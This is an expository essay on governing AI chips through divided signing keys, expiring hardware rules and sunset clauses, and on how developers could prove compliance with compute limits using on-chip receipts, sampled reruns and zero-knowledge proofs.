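Suppose there are five holders, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to sign something they should not. The 10% is only illustrative. For k = 3, there are ten groups of exactly three corrupt holders, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five corrupt holders gives a 0.86% chance that at least three are corrupt. The table also shows the opposite danger, in which each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign. In the last column, one government forces two of the five to sign, and each of the other three has a 10%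 chance of being corrupt.

| Signatures required (k) | Holders needed to block | Chance that enough are corrupt to act | Chance that enough refuse to block | Chance of abuse if a government compels two holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% |

If each key holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt, giving five people a full copy each makes abuse about four times as likely as trusting one person. Requiring two of the five to act together is barely safer than trusting one. Requiring three reduces the risk of abuse to less than 1%, and the risk of obstruction is equally small.

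That protection depends on the holders acting independently. If a government compels two of them to sign, a corrupt signature requires only one more corrupt holder among the remaining three, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the government tries this, the overall risk is about 3.5%, four times what it would be if the holders were independent. Requiring four signatures would reduce the risk, but the same government could then block every signature by ordering its two holders to refuse.

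Protection therefore depends on how many shares one authority can command, rather than how many people hold them. Shamir shows that a scheme can deliberately give some people more weight. If a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, then the president can sign a cheque alone under a threshold of three. If everyone holding a treaty body's shares lived in one country, the body would have unintentionally given that country the same power to act alone.

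### Permission to run or an order to stop

Whom a signing threshold protects depends on what the signature does. If a chip runs unless it receives a signed order to stop, k of the n keyholders must agree before anyone loses their computing. If a chip needs k signatures to renew an expiring licence, a method that also works against chips kept offline, any n − k + 1 keyholders can stop it by refusing to sign, once its current licence runs out.

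Buterin's proposal to require weekly signatures from three international bodies shows this effect most strongly, because all three must sign. Any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI hardware by not signing, and a cyber attack that destroys one body's key would also stop it. If each body independently had a 10% chance of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified stop would be 27%. The signal covers all the hardware or none, which discourages such refusals, but an international body owns few data centres and might lose less from a shutdown than its members would.

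This is a reasonable choice for what Buterin wanted. In *d/acc* he proposes the scheme only in case something more "muscular" than legal liability is needed, and as a stopgap, because he expects that within about five years a laptop could do what once required a supercomputer. A pause that one party can trigger is more likely to happen when it is needed. He also requires that at least one signer have no military ties, so that militaries could not agree among themselves to keep going. The three signatures protect the public against reckless developers but do little to protect developers against the signers. Buterin's claim that merely having this power would cause developers little harm depends on no signer using it badly.

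*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a chip could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. If each of three states had an independent 10% chance of refusing without justification, the risk of an unjustified stop would fall from 27% when all three must approve to 0.1% when any one can.

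But if any one of several states can license a project, one lenient state can keep anything running. If each of three states had a 10% chance of licensing a project that ought to stop, at least one would license it 27% of the time. Requiring two of three signatures would make wrongful approval and wrongful refusal equally likely, at 2.8% each. Aarne and Petrie also hope that licences could solve what they call the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost chips that it has really moved to a secret data centre. Others would be reassured if the missing chips verifiably could not get licences, but under an any-of-several rule the government that hid the chips could license them itself.

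Sometimes the aim is to be able to stop other people's chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute, a power not meant for regular use, so that states falling behind in AI could bargain with those ahead. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a milder version, in which allied chipmaking states could require hardware that lets a frontier training run begin only after several parties have signed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions that its licences could also require agreement among several independent bodies. According to Ansari, no one has a prototype of multiparty approval for training runs. Ansari leaves open how the signers would manage their keys and what should happen when one of them does not respond.

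### Unanimity or a supermajority

A licence controls whether a chip runs, and updates to the rules control what it may do while running. The question of how many parties must sign has been argued in most detail for these updates, in the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a separate security processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can block whatever breaks the rules in its firmware. It accepts new firmware only if k of n authorised parties have signed it.

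Aarne and Petrie's 2025 report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines who these parties should be. In its basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign every change. Each approver can therefore veto a new rule, which prevents a majority from using the rules for its own political ends. The factory writes the approvers' public keys into the processor when it assembles the device. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

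The drawback of requiring unanimity is that the most risk-tolerant approver decides when to tighten the rules. Five approvers might agree on the evidence but want to restrict a kind of training when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% respectively. Under unanimity, the restriction passes only at 30%, while a three-of-five vote would pass it at 5%. Adding approvers slows negotiation and makes it more likely that one of them is very tolerant. Once a strict rule is in force, the most cautious approver can also stop the others from relaxing it. A great deal therefore depends on the rules that the chips start with.

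A veto can also protect a state that cheats. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw in the hardware, uses it to free its own chips from the rules, and then refuses to sign the repair, leaving everyone else bound. Since updates would also expire, such a state might even threaten to let the others' chips lock down by refusing to sign new ones.

The alternative is a supermajority, perhaps with more votes for larger states and some for multinational companies. No single state could then hold up a repair, but the others could combine against it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip or model mainly used by one state, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to make the leading AI power share its technology. To be safe, a state needs enough votes to block changes alone. Their report puts this at n − k votes, where n is the total and k is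 the threshold, but the correct number is n − k + 1. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state with three votes leaves the other seven free to act, so it needs four.

Major states would probably insist on that many, which would in effect make them approvers. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the unanimous version for this reason, but also see a case for supermajorities. A rule that lets most states restrain one of them may be the best protection against a single state gaining too much power, and governments that don't know which of them will be ahead might agree to it in advance.

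Whether a minority's protection lasts depends on who can change the list of signers. Petrie and colleagues would let each update change both the list and the number of votes required. If the threshold is four out of five, four signers could then approve an update that removes the fifth. If every signer must approve, nobody can be removed without signing the update, but a single lost key would permanently block rule changes unless the chips had some other way to recover. Petrie and colleagues list stolen and deleted keys, and the consequences of changing the signers, among the questions that need more research.

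### Who can change the lock

Dividing a licence key gives little protection if someone else can replace the software that checks it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding licences through a firmware update, ideally to chips that customers already own. The updated firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chipmaker's signature protects the firmware from changes.

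The regulator could split its private key among five holders, but the chipmaker could still sign new firmware that contains a different regulator's key or skips the check. A thief with the chipmaker's signing key, or a government that can give the chipmaker orders, could do the same. If the chance of any of these happening were 10%, the risk of abuse under a three-of-five licence key would rise from 0.9% to about 11%, with almost all of it coming from the chipmaker's undivided key. FlexHEG avoids this by requiring the approvers' signatures on the firmware. An attacker would then have to compromise the factory that writes in the approvers' keys, or break into the enclosure.

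### Three systems that divided keys

Engineers have long split control over dangerous or valuable secrets among several holders. For each system, it is useful to ask whether the holders were independent in law, meaning that nobody could lawfully order enough of them to act, and independent in fact, meaning that nobody could bypass or pressure them.

The US government split its copy of each Clipper encryption chip's key into two halves, and either half alone looked like a random number. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to hold one half, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division the other. Both would release their halves when a law-enforcement agency certified that it had legal authority for a wiretap.

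The two agents were not legally independent, because both belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. If two independent holders each had a 10% chance of abusing their half, the chance that both would do so was 1%, but if one president could order both to do it, the chance was closer to that of the president giving the order. The agents were not very independent in practice either, since the Treasury also ran agencies that carried out wiretaps, such as the Secret Service. The attorney general's 1994 procedures for releasing keys expressly gave no rights to the people under surveillance, who therefore could not have enforced the split in court. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote that a future system could use private escrow agents, but Clipper itself never won many users.

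The researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could defeat the system without obtaining either half of a key. Each call carried a field that identified the chip whose key officials should request, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. By trying random values, a user could produce a false field that the chip at the other end of the call accepted.

**The root of the domain-name system.** Computers use the domain-name system to find the address that belongs to a name, such as a website's. Since 2010 a cryptographic key has authenticated the top level of this directory, so that users' software can detect forged entries. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from around the world who do not work for ICANN. About four times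 a year, at least three of a site's officers go there and unlock the boxes containing the smart cards that activate the devices. Another seven people hold cards for recovering the key from backups, which requires five of them.

The thresholds favour continuity, since three of seven officers are enough to proceed and five would have to stay away to stop a ceremony. The officers have little legal power, though. ICANN appoints them and owns the devices, and both sites are in the United States, so a court order there could reach everything that matters, whatever the officers' nationalities. Their keys open boxes that a locksmith could also open. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, officers sent their keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video.

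The arrangement is stronger than this suggests, because it works mainly by making misuse visible. ICANN publishes the script for each ceremony and streams it, and the officers are specialists whose reputations depend on objecting if something looks wrong. As a final safeguard, anyone who runs the software that checks the root can tell it to trust a different key, which the owner of an AI chip with an approver's key in its hardware could not do.

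**Locks on nuclear weapons.** In an American missile silo's control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a crew in another centre has to do the same. The officers are independent enough in practice to stop one person from starting a war in a fit of madness, but they have no legal independence, because both belong to one chain of command. No statute requires anyone else to consent when the president orders a launch, so the two keys enforce the president's control without limiting it.

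Coded locks called permissive action links serve the same purpose. In 1960, members of Congress visiting allied air bases in Europe saw aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. An ally could have taken the bombs, although they legally belonged to the United States. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks on the weapons in Europe, with the codes in American hands. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had for years set the codes for its missiles in the United States to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, but if Blair was right, the organisation that the locks were meant to restrain had left them open.

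Britain had a different arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles that it hosted from about 1959 to 1963. A British officer held the key that launched the missile and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. Each officer took orders only from his own government, so the two were independent in law and, by most accounts, in practice. Either government could also have prevented a launch that the other considered essential.

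## Rules that expire and rights that cannot be revoked

Key holders who can veto any change may fail to agree on one. The effect of a deadlock depends on what a chip does when no new signature arrives. It could stop, carry on under the old rules, or fall back to a reduced set of permissions. Lawmakers make a similar choice when they decide whether a power expires or continues if they do nothing.

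### Rules with a three-month life

In the FlexHEG design, the approvers change a chip's rules by signing firmware updates. An owner who dislikes a new rule could decline to install the update. That does no harm if the system only produces evidence, because a chip's attestation shows which rules it is running. If the rules are supposed to bind everyone, owners need a reason to install the updates. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each update a lifetime, such as three months. The device tracks the time with its own clock and locks down if the owner has not installed a newer update when the lifetime ends. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers can replace faulty firmware quickly.

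Aarne and Petrie also consider letting owners attest to their firmware version and threatening those who fall behind on updates, but this leaves two ways to cheat. If a chip can go back to earlier firmware, its owner can attest to the new version and then reinstall the old one. If it can't, a state can delay its own update until everyone else has installed theirs, and for a while it alone can do what the new rules forbid.

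*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a variant in which each chip needs a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware version allowed. An owner who renewed a three-month licence just before a new rule came out could ignore the rule for three months. Shorter licences would close that gap but give owners more work. If the device measured time by counting processor cycles, an owner could also save up cycles by running the chip less, and a three-month licence would last six months on a chip that ran half the time.

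If the approvers adopt an abusive rule, the delay also gives owners up to three months to go to court, or to persuade an approver to change its mind, before their chips must enforce it. Shorter lifetimes allow faster corrections but also let abusive rules take effect sooner.

Expiring updates work only if the chip refuses older firmware, which still carries valid signatures. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security chips in cars, describes the usual methods: version counters in tamper-resistant memory and fuses that the chip burns permanently. These protections could obstruct a court ruling. If judges struck down version 7 of the rules, the chips could not reload version 6. The approvers would have to sign a version 8 that restored the old rules, and if they refused, the owners' chips would stay the same despite the ruling.

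### The hostage problem

If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every chip locks down when the current one expires, so any approver with a veto can use the approaching deadline to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer approvers extend the current rules than are needed to change them. For example, a new rule might need every signature, while an extension might need only one. Disagreement would then leave the old rules in place.

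But if extensions are easy to sign, an approver can sign one secretly. Suppose three states agree that new evidence justifies stricter rules, and all sign the update. One of them then privately signs an extension of the previous version and loads it in some of its own data centres. The chips there have no information about the update, so they keep running the old rules while the other states' chips follow the new ones.

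With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can extend them secretly | Who can force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |

Aarne and Petrie point out that if only two of the three signatures are required, two approvers could make demands of the third. They could avoid the lockdown themselves by signing an extension and loading it on their own chips, while keeping it from the third state, whose chips would stop.

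Aarne and Petrie suggest two further remedies. Chips could attest to their firmware version, so that inspectors would notice any running the old rules. A state could still hide some chips from the inspectors, however. Alternatively, each approver's private key could sit inside a FlexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The proof of publication that Buterin suggests for his weekly signatures might also help. If the old firmware accepted an extension only with proof that the signers had published it, the third state could see the extension and use it too.

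Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should proceed only with the consent of all major parties. This would be easier to accept if a deadlock stopped only the chips used for research, not those running finished AI systems.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

A baseline ruleset is the minimum computing that a chip always permits, whatever the operators decide. When the full rules expire, the device falls back to the baseline instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If a chip always allows small computations, for example, the approvers cannot impose a universal ban on a small model whose answers they dislike.

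*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to define the minimum that chips can do without a licence. The first is by size, with chips free to run any job in a small cluster whose outside links are too slow for it to join a larger one. The second is a list of jobs that some authority has signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards or a common scientific simulation. If the list included the most popular models, most of the chips that serve AI to the public might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

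A baseline weakens the hostage threat because a lapse would no longer stop everything. Aarne and Petrie think it could make a separate extension mechanism unnecessary. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since an outvoted state could let its rules lapse and live with the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would therefore protect a hospital or a small company much better than a leading AI laboratory, which would still depend on the approvers.

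Nobody can reliably repair a permanent guarantee. If an update could rewrite the baseline without the owner's consent, the operators could revoke it, so part of the logic has to be unchangeable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this a major downside, because engineers could fix a security flaw in the fallback version only if users cooperated, and the users exploiting the flaw would have the least reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too challenging for early versions of the technology, though designers might add it later.

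It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. A generous baseline would let owners ignore the rules and do most of what they wanted, while a very strict one would hardly differ from a lockdown. A baseline that works now may not work later, since developers are already learning to train models over slow connections. Lists of safe jobs have a similar weakness, because people may discover what a model can do only long after someone has irrevocably approved it. If each state could add to the list by itself, it could exempt its own projects from the international rules.

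Designers could limit how the rules may change instead of guaranteeing some computing forever. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that changing a number within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. For example, a simple majority might be allowed to move a training threshold anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, but not below 10^26. A chip can check such a limit but not whether a new rule unfairly disadvantages one country, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could state a principle against such rules precisely enough for a machine.

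### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet is a restriction under which the rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version leaves out forced updates. Owners then install a new ruleset only if it gives them something they want, and they don't have to worry that a later update will make their chips report to someone.

In exchange, the authorities give up the power to tighten the rules when evidence of a new danger appears, to add new kinds of control later, and to make owners install security fixes. If the original firmware fails to block something it should, an owner who benefits from the mistake can keep that firmware for the life of the chip.

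A ratchet therefore makes most sense if the rules start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident that persuades everyone the danger is real but leaves its extent unclear. New chips might then block all computations above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which kinds were safe. The first chips would go to data centres that ran approved models, and research would move to the new hardware after a pause. They concede this may seem extreme, though almost all the world's existing chips would initially remain outside the rules. Better algorithms could eventually make computations below the threshold dangerous too, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering it.

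Owners may also have less freedom to refuse updates than the ratchet is meant to guarantee. In the same scenario, chips used for research could block the transfer of advanced models to any chip that lacked newer controls. An owner could still keep the old firmware, but a cloud company would probably accept the update rather than lose the ability to offer the best models.

Petrie and colleagues describe a gentler arrangement, in which owners bind their own chips to rules for a fixed period. Owners cannot cancel the commitment early, and other parties can verify it. Rivals could exchange such commitments and promise to renew them some time before they expire, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. If nobody acts, the chips become free again, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's main design they lock down.

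### How sunset clauses have worked

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. People who want to keep the power must therefore argue for renewal, and supporters of sunset clauses hope this forces them to justify how they have used it. US surveillance law is a good test because Congress has put end dates on several powers and has had to revisit them repeatedly.

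Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the government demand business records in security investigations. The power had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The power expired briefly in 2015, and Congress brought it back in a narrower form that left the bulk records with the phone companies. The expiry date gave reformers leverage, but they learned how the agency was using the power only through Snowden's leak.

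By 2019 the NSA had stopped using the narrower programme as well, after it received records it had no right to collect. The administration still asked Congress to make the authority permanent. Congress let it lapse in March 2020, though investigators could still use it in cases begun earlier. The Senate passed an amended renewal that May by 80 votes to 16, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped the bill. Letting the power lapse was easier because the agency had already stopped using its most controversial part.

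Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case because the agencies rely on it heavily. It requires American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal extended it to 20 April 2026.

As that date approached, reformers in both parties wanted agents to obtain a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that a five-year extension failed and Congress gave itself ten more days. Congress later moved the date to 12 June. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, in a bill that would also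 have banned a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Democratic support had fallen after the president chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. The law expired on 12 June, the first missed deadline in nearly two decades according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026).

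The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes the clause that allowed this, under which existing orders "shall continue in effect" until they expire. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that companies might start refusing to comply.

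The sunset has therefore worked as a bargaining deadline rather than an off-switch. Banner and Backbone quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning officials that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". He wanted to renew Section 702 before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform. They disagree about what should happen, but both believe the expiry has made change more likely.

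The renewals have a mixed record. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) counts more than 50 reforms in the 2024 law. FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show searches for Americans' information falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the 2024 law codified approval procedures the FBI already had, so it probably did not cause all of the decline. Goitein (2026) argues that the FBI failed to track all its searches, and that the same law greatly expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help. A renewal debate gives critics a chance to limit the agencies' power, but it also gives the agencies a chance to ask for more.

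Legislators may also renew a power without debating it separately. In November supporters of Section 702 were trying to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Negotiators had not decided by 18 November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that adding the renewal without adequate debate and a vote would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". The same bill includes the Chip Security Act.

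Sunset clauses outside surveillance have produced similar results. About three dozen American states passed laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s that ended government agencies unless legislators renewed them. Several later abandoned the practice because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas gave the job to a commission with its own staff, and its reviews have led to the abolition or merger of dozens of agencies. Parliament repeatedly renewed or re-enacted Britain's "temporary" Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000. These cases suggest that an expiry date does little on its own, and that reviewers also need time, information and a realistic chance to refuse renewal.

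### When the chips outlive the law

The effect of an expiry date depends largely on who must act to renew the power. Section 702 expires unless both houses of Congress renew it, usually with the president's signature. A US national emergency formally lapses after a year, but the president can continue it by publishing a notice. Congress can stop it only by passing a law, overriding a veto if necessary, so in practice such a power renews by default.

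The statute behind US export controls expired in 2001, but presidents kept the rules in force for 17 years under emergency powers that they renewed annually. In 2018, Congress passed a replacement with no end date as part of that year's defence bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforced the controls throughout, would also enforce the new rules on chips. If a chip mandate had a sunset clause, a president might likewise try to use emergency powers to keep it in force, unless the law ruled that out.

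The hardware adds a further problem. Suppose a law requires licence checks in AI chips and expires after five years, and a chip stays useful for seven. A chip sold in the law's last week would contain the mechanism for almost seven years after the law had gone. What happens to it depends on both defaults:

| What the chip does without a new signature | If the law ends by default | If the law renews by default |
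|---|---|---|
| It stops | Chips stop once nobody has authority to sign licences | The operator controls the chip for its whole life |
| It falls back to a baseline | Small-scale work continues and large-scale work stops | The operator controls large-scale work only |
| It runs freely after a date fixed in the hardware | The law and the control can end together | The control ends on that date, and a longer mandate needs new chips |

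An expiring law is especially bad when combined with chips that stop without a signature. A sunset clause should favour the people whom the power restrains, but here they would lose their computing if the law lapsed. Chip owners who had opposed the mandate would have to lobby for its renewal, and any group of legislators able to block renewal would have the same leverage as a FlexHEG approver who refuses to sign. The clause in Section 702 extended the agencies' power for nine months, but a similar clause in a licensing system would not solve this problem, because the owners' licences would stay valid only until they ran out, and then the chips would stop.

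If a location-reporting mandate expired, the legal duty to report would end, but the software would remain, and a chipmaker could still require customers to use it as a condition of sale.

Legislators could require operators to sign a permanent release in advance and split the key that unlocks it into shares held by independent parties, who would publish them if the law expired. This would free existing chips without relying on a government that had just lost its power over them. But a thief who obtained enough of the shares could release every chip early, including smuggled ones.

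Alternatively, manufacturers could build the end date into circuits that no update can change. The operators could not then extend their control over chips already in use, and if Congress renewed the law, the renewal would apply only to new chips. The clock would also have to resist being sped up, because owners would want to reach the release date early, whereas owners facing an expiring licence want to slow it down.

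## Proving compliance without revealing the work

An expiry date limits how long an operator holds power, but the operator can still learn other people's secrets in the meantime. Checking almost any rule about AI training requires learning something about the training, and a developer's methods are very valuable to its rivals. Cryptographers and chip designers have therefore looked for ways to show that a developer obeyed a rule while revealing almost nothing else.

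Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The overseer needs to know only whether the claim is true. The developer would like to hide the exact total, the model's design, the training data and the finished model. In units of 10^24 operations, the limit is 100, and we will assume the true total is 87.

### Asking the developer, or sending an inspector

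The simplest method is to have developers report their own computing use. O'Gara and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25. Ansari points out that the American, European and British approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent way to check them.

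An overseer that relies on a developer's own reports learns only what the developer chooses to write. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that owns its data centre and claims that 80% of the chips serve customers while 20% train models, when all the chips are working on one training run. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider's records could expose the lie, but here there is no cloud provider.

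An inspector who can read the logs, the code and saved copies of the model would catch most lies, but would also learn most of the developer's secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the inspector could read the records in a controlled room, where the developer watches what she looks at, and leave with only what she remembers. An AI system might eventually take her place and report only its conclusion. The developer could also keep the logs sealed unless something went wrong, or hand them over after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost their value. But these audits take skilled engineers a lot of time, because a dishonest developer can disguise one kind of work as another.

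### Receipts from the chips

In the FlexHEG design, the security processor that guards each AI chip could count the chip's operations and sign a receipt for the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how the receipts would follow the data through a training run:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory, and its security processor opens a log with a count of zero for that chip.
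2. The processor raises the count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor copies any entries that it lacks. Where it already has an entry, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the model is finished, the processors add up the entries and sign a statement about the total.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 40 units of work and sends the result to chip B, which performs 30 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 70, A would add its own 40 again, and the total of 110 would make an honest developer appear to have broken the limit. With separate entries, A's log shows 40 for A and 30 for B, for a correct total of 70. Real runs use many thousands of chips, each doing far less than one unit, but a log with a million entries would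 take up only about 30 megabytes.

The processors can then remove detail from the receipt before it leaves the data centre. For example, they can replace a list of what each chip contributed with a total of 87, then replace that total with "fewer than 100". The overseer sees only the final statement and a signature.

Data that comes from outside is harder to account for. A developer could do much of the training in advance on other machines and feed in the result as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect samples of the data, confirm that people wrote it, and sign its fingerprint. Alternatively, the processor could accept outside data only if its fingerprint had been on record for a minimum period. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which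 would take more than two years. However, an auditor who inspects training data learns something about it, and developers now train on a lot of text that other models wrote, so a test for human authorship would reject much legitimate data. The count of operations also misses work that never reaches the model, such as failed attempts at generating training examples.

Nobody has built such a system. Ansari rates on-chip counting as requiring R&D, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, then four more years to deploy it widely enough. The counters already in Nvidia's chips could be used sooner in cooperative data centres. But engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so their readings would be weak evidence if a developer were determined to cheat.

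### Repeating a random sample of the work

An overseer who does not trust a counting device can rerun part of the training instead. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme in 2023. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the system would take snapshots of the chips' memory at random moments and keep a fingerprint of each in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer would hand over snapshots that matched the fingerprints, along with the code and data that led from one snapshot to the next. The overseer could then rerun a stretch of the training and check whether it reached the state the developer claimed.

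The overseer can check the developer's log by rerunning a random sample of its segments. Suppose the log divides the run into 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. Each random pick has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 picks are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The overseer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. It would need about the same number of picks if the log had ten million segments, because the chance depends on the share of segments that are false. If only 0.1% were false, 300 picks would find one just 26% of the time, and the overseer would need about 3,000 picks to reach 95%.

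A developer who wants to hide computing may need only one false segment, though. It could secretly train a model with 10^27 operations, then present the result as the starting point of a short and otherwise honest log. If the log had 10,000 segments and the overseer checked 300 at random, it would have a 3% chance of finding the false one. The overseer should always check the first segment, where the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) should be random values that anyone can regenerate from a stated recipe, and any segment in which the weights changed unusually fast.

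Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments costs 3% as much as the original run, or at least $3 million if the run cost $100 million. Dividing the log into 100,000 segments would cut this to $300,000, but the developer would have to keep 100,000 copies of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so the copies would fill 200 petabytes. The repeated segments will also rarely match the originals exactly, because chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can vary. The overseer has to accept small differences, which leaves the developer a little room to cheat.

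Sampling does little to protect the developer's secrets. The overseer needs the weights, code and data for each segment it repeats, and weights from late in the run are almost the finished model. In the FlexHEG design, the security processor could avoid this disclosure by repeating a random portion of the chip's calculations inside the sealed enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving the processor enough computing power to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

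### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could convince the overseer without showing it any of this. The proof begins with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To make the simplest kind, the developer joins the secret number to a long random number and computes a fingerprint of the result. After publishing the fingerprint, the developer cannot switch to a different secret, because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The random number keeps the secret hidden, since without it the overseer could compute the fingerprint of every number up to 200 and see which one matched.

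Another kind of commitment allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. Everybody agrees on a large prime and two public numbers, g and h. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes the remainder of g^m × h^r after division by the prime. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so multiplying the commitments to 40, 30 and 17 gives a commitment to 87. The overseer can do this without knowing the hidden numbers.

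The developer still has to show that the hidden total is below 100:

1. The overseer divides g^99 by the commitment to the total. The result is a commitment to 99 minus the total, which in this case is 12, though the overseer does not know that.
2. The developer writes 12 as a seven-digit binary number, 0001100, and publishes a commitment to each digit.
3. The overseer raises each of these commitments to the power of its place value (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1) and multiplies the results. They should equal the commitment from step 1. The developer chooses its random numbers so that they do.
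4. The developer proves that each digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.

Seven binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 127, so 99 minus the total cannot be negative, and the total must be at most 99. If the true total were 130, the developer would have to represent −31 with those digits, which is impossible.

Step 4 relies on a short exchange. A commitment to 0 is h^r, so the developer can prove that a digit is 0 by showing that it knows r. For example, with a prime of 23, h = 3 and r = 7, the commitment is 2, the remainder when 3^7 is divided by 23. The developer picks another random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 3^4, which is 12. The overseer replies with a random challenge, 3. The developer answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which it can shorten to 3 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here. The overseer then checks that 3^3 and 12 × 2^3 leave the same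 remainder, which is 4.

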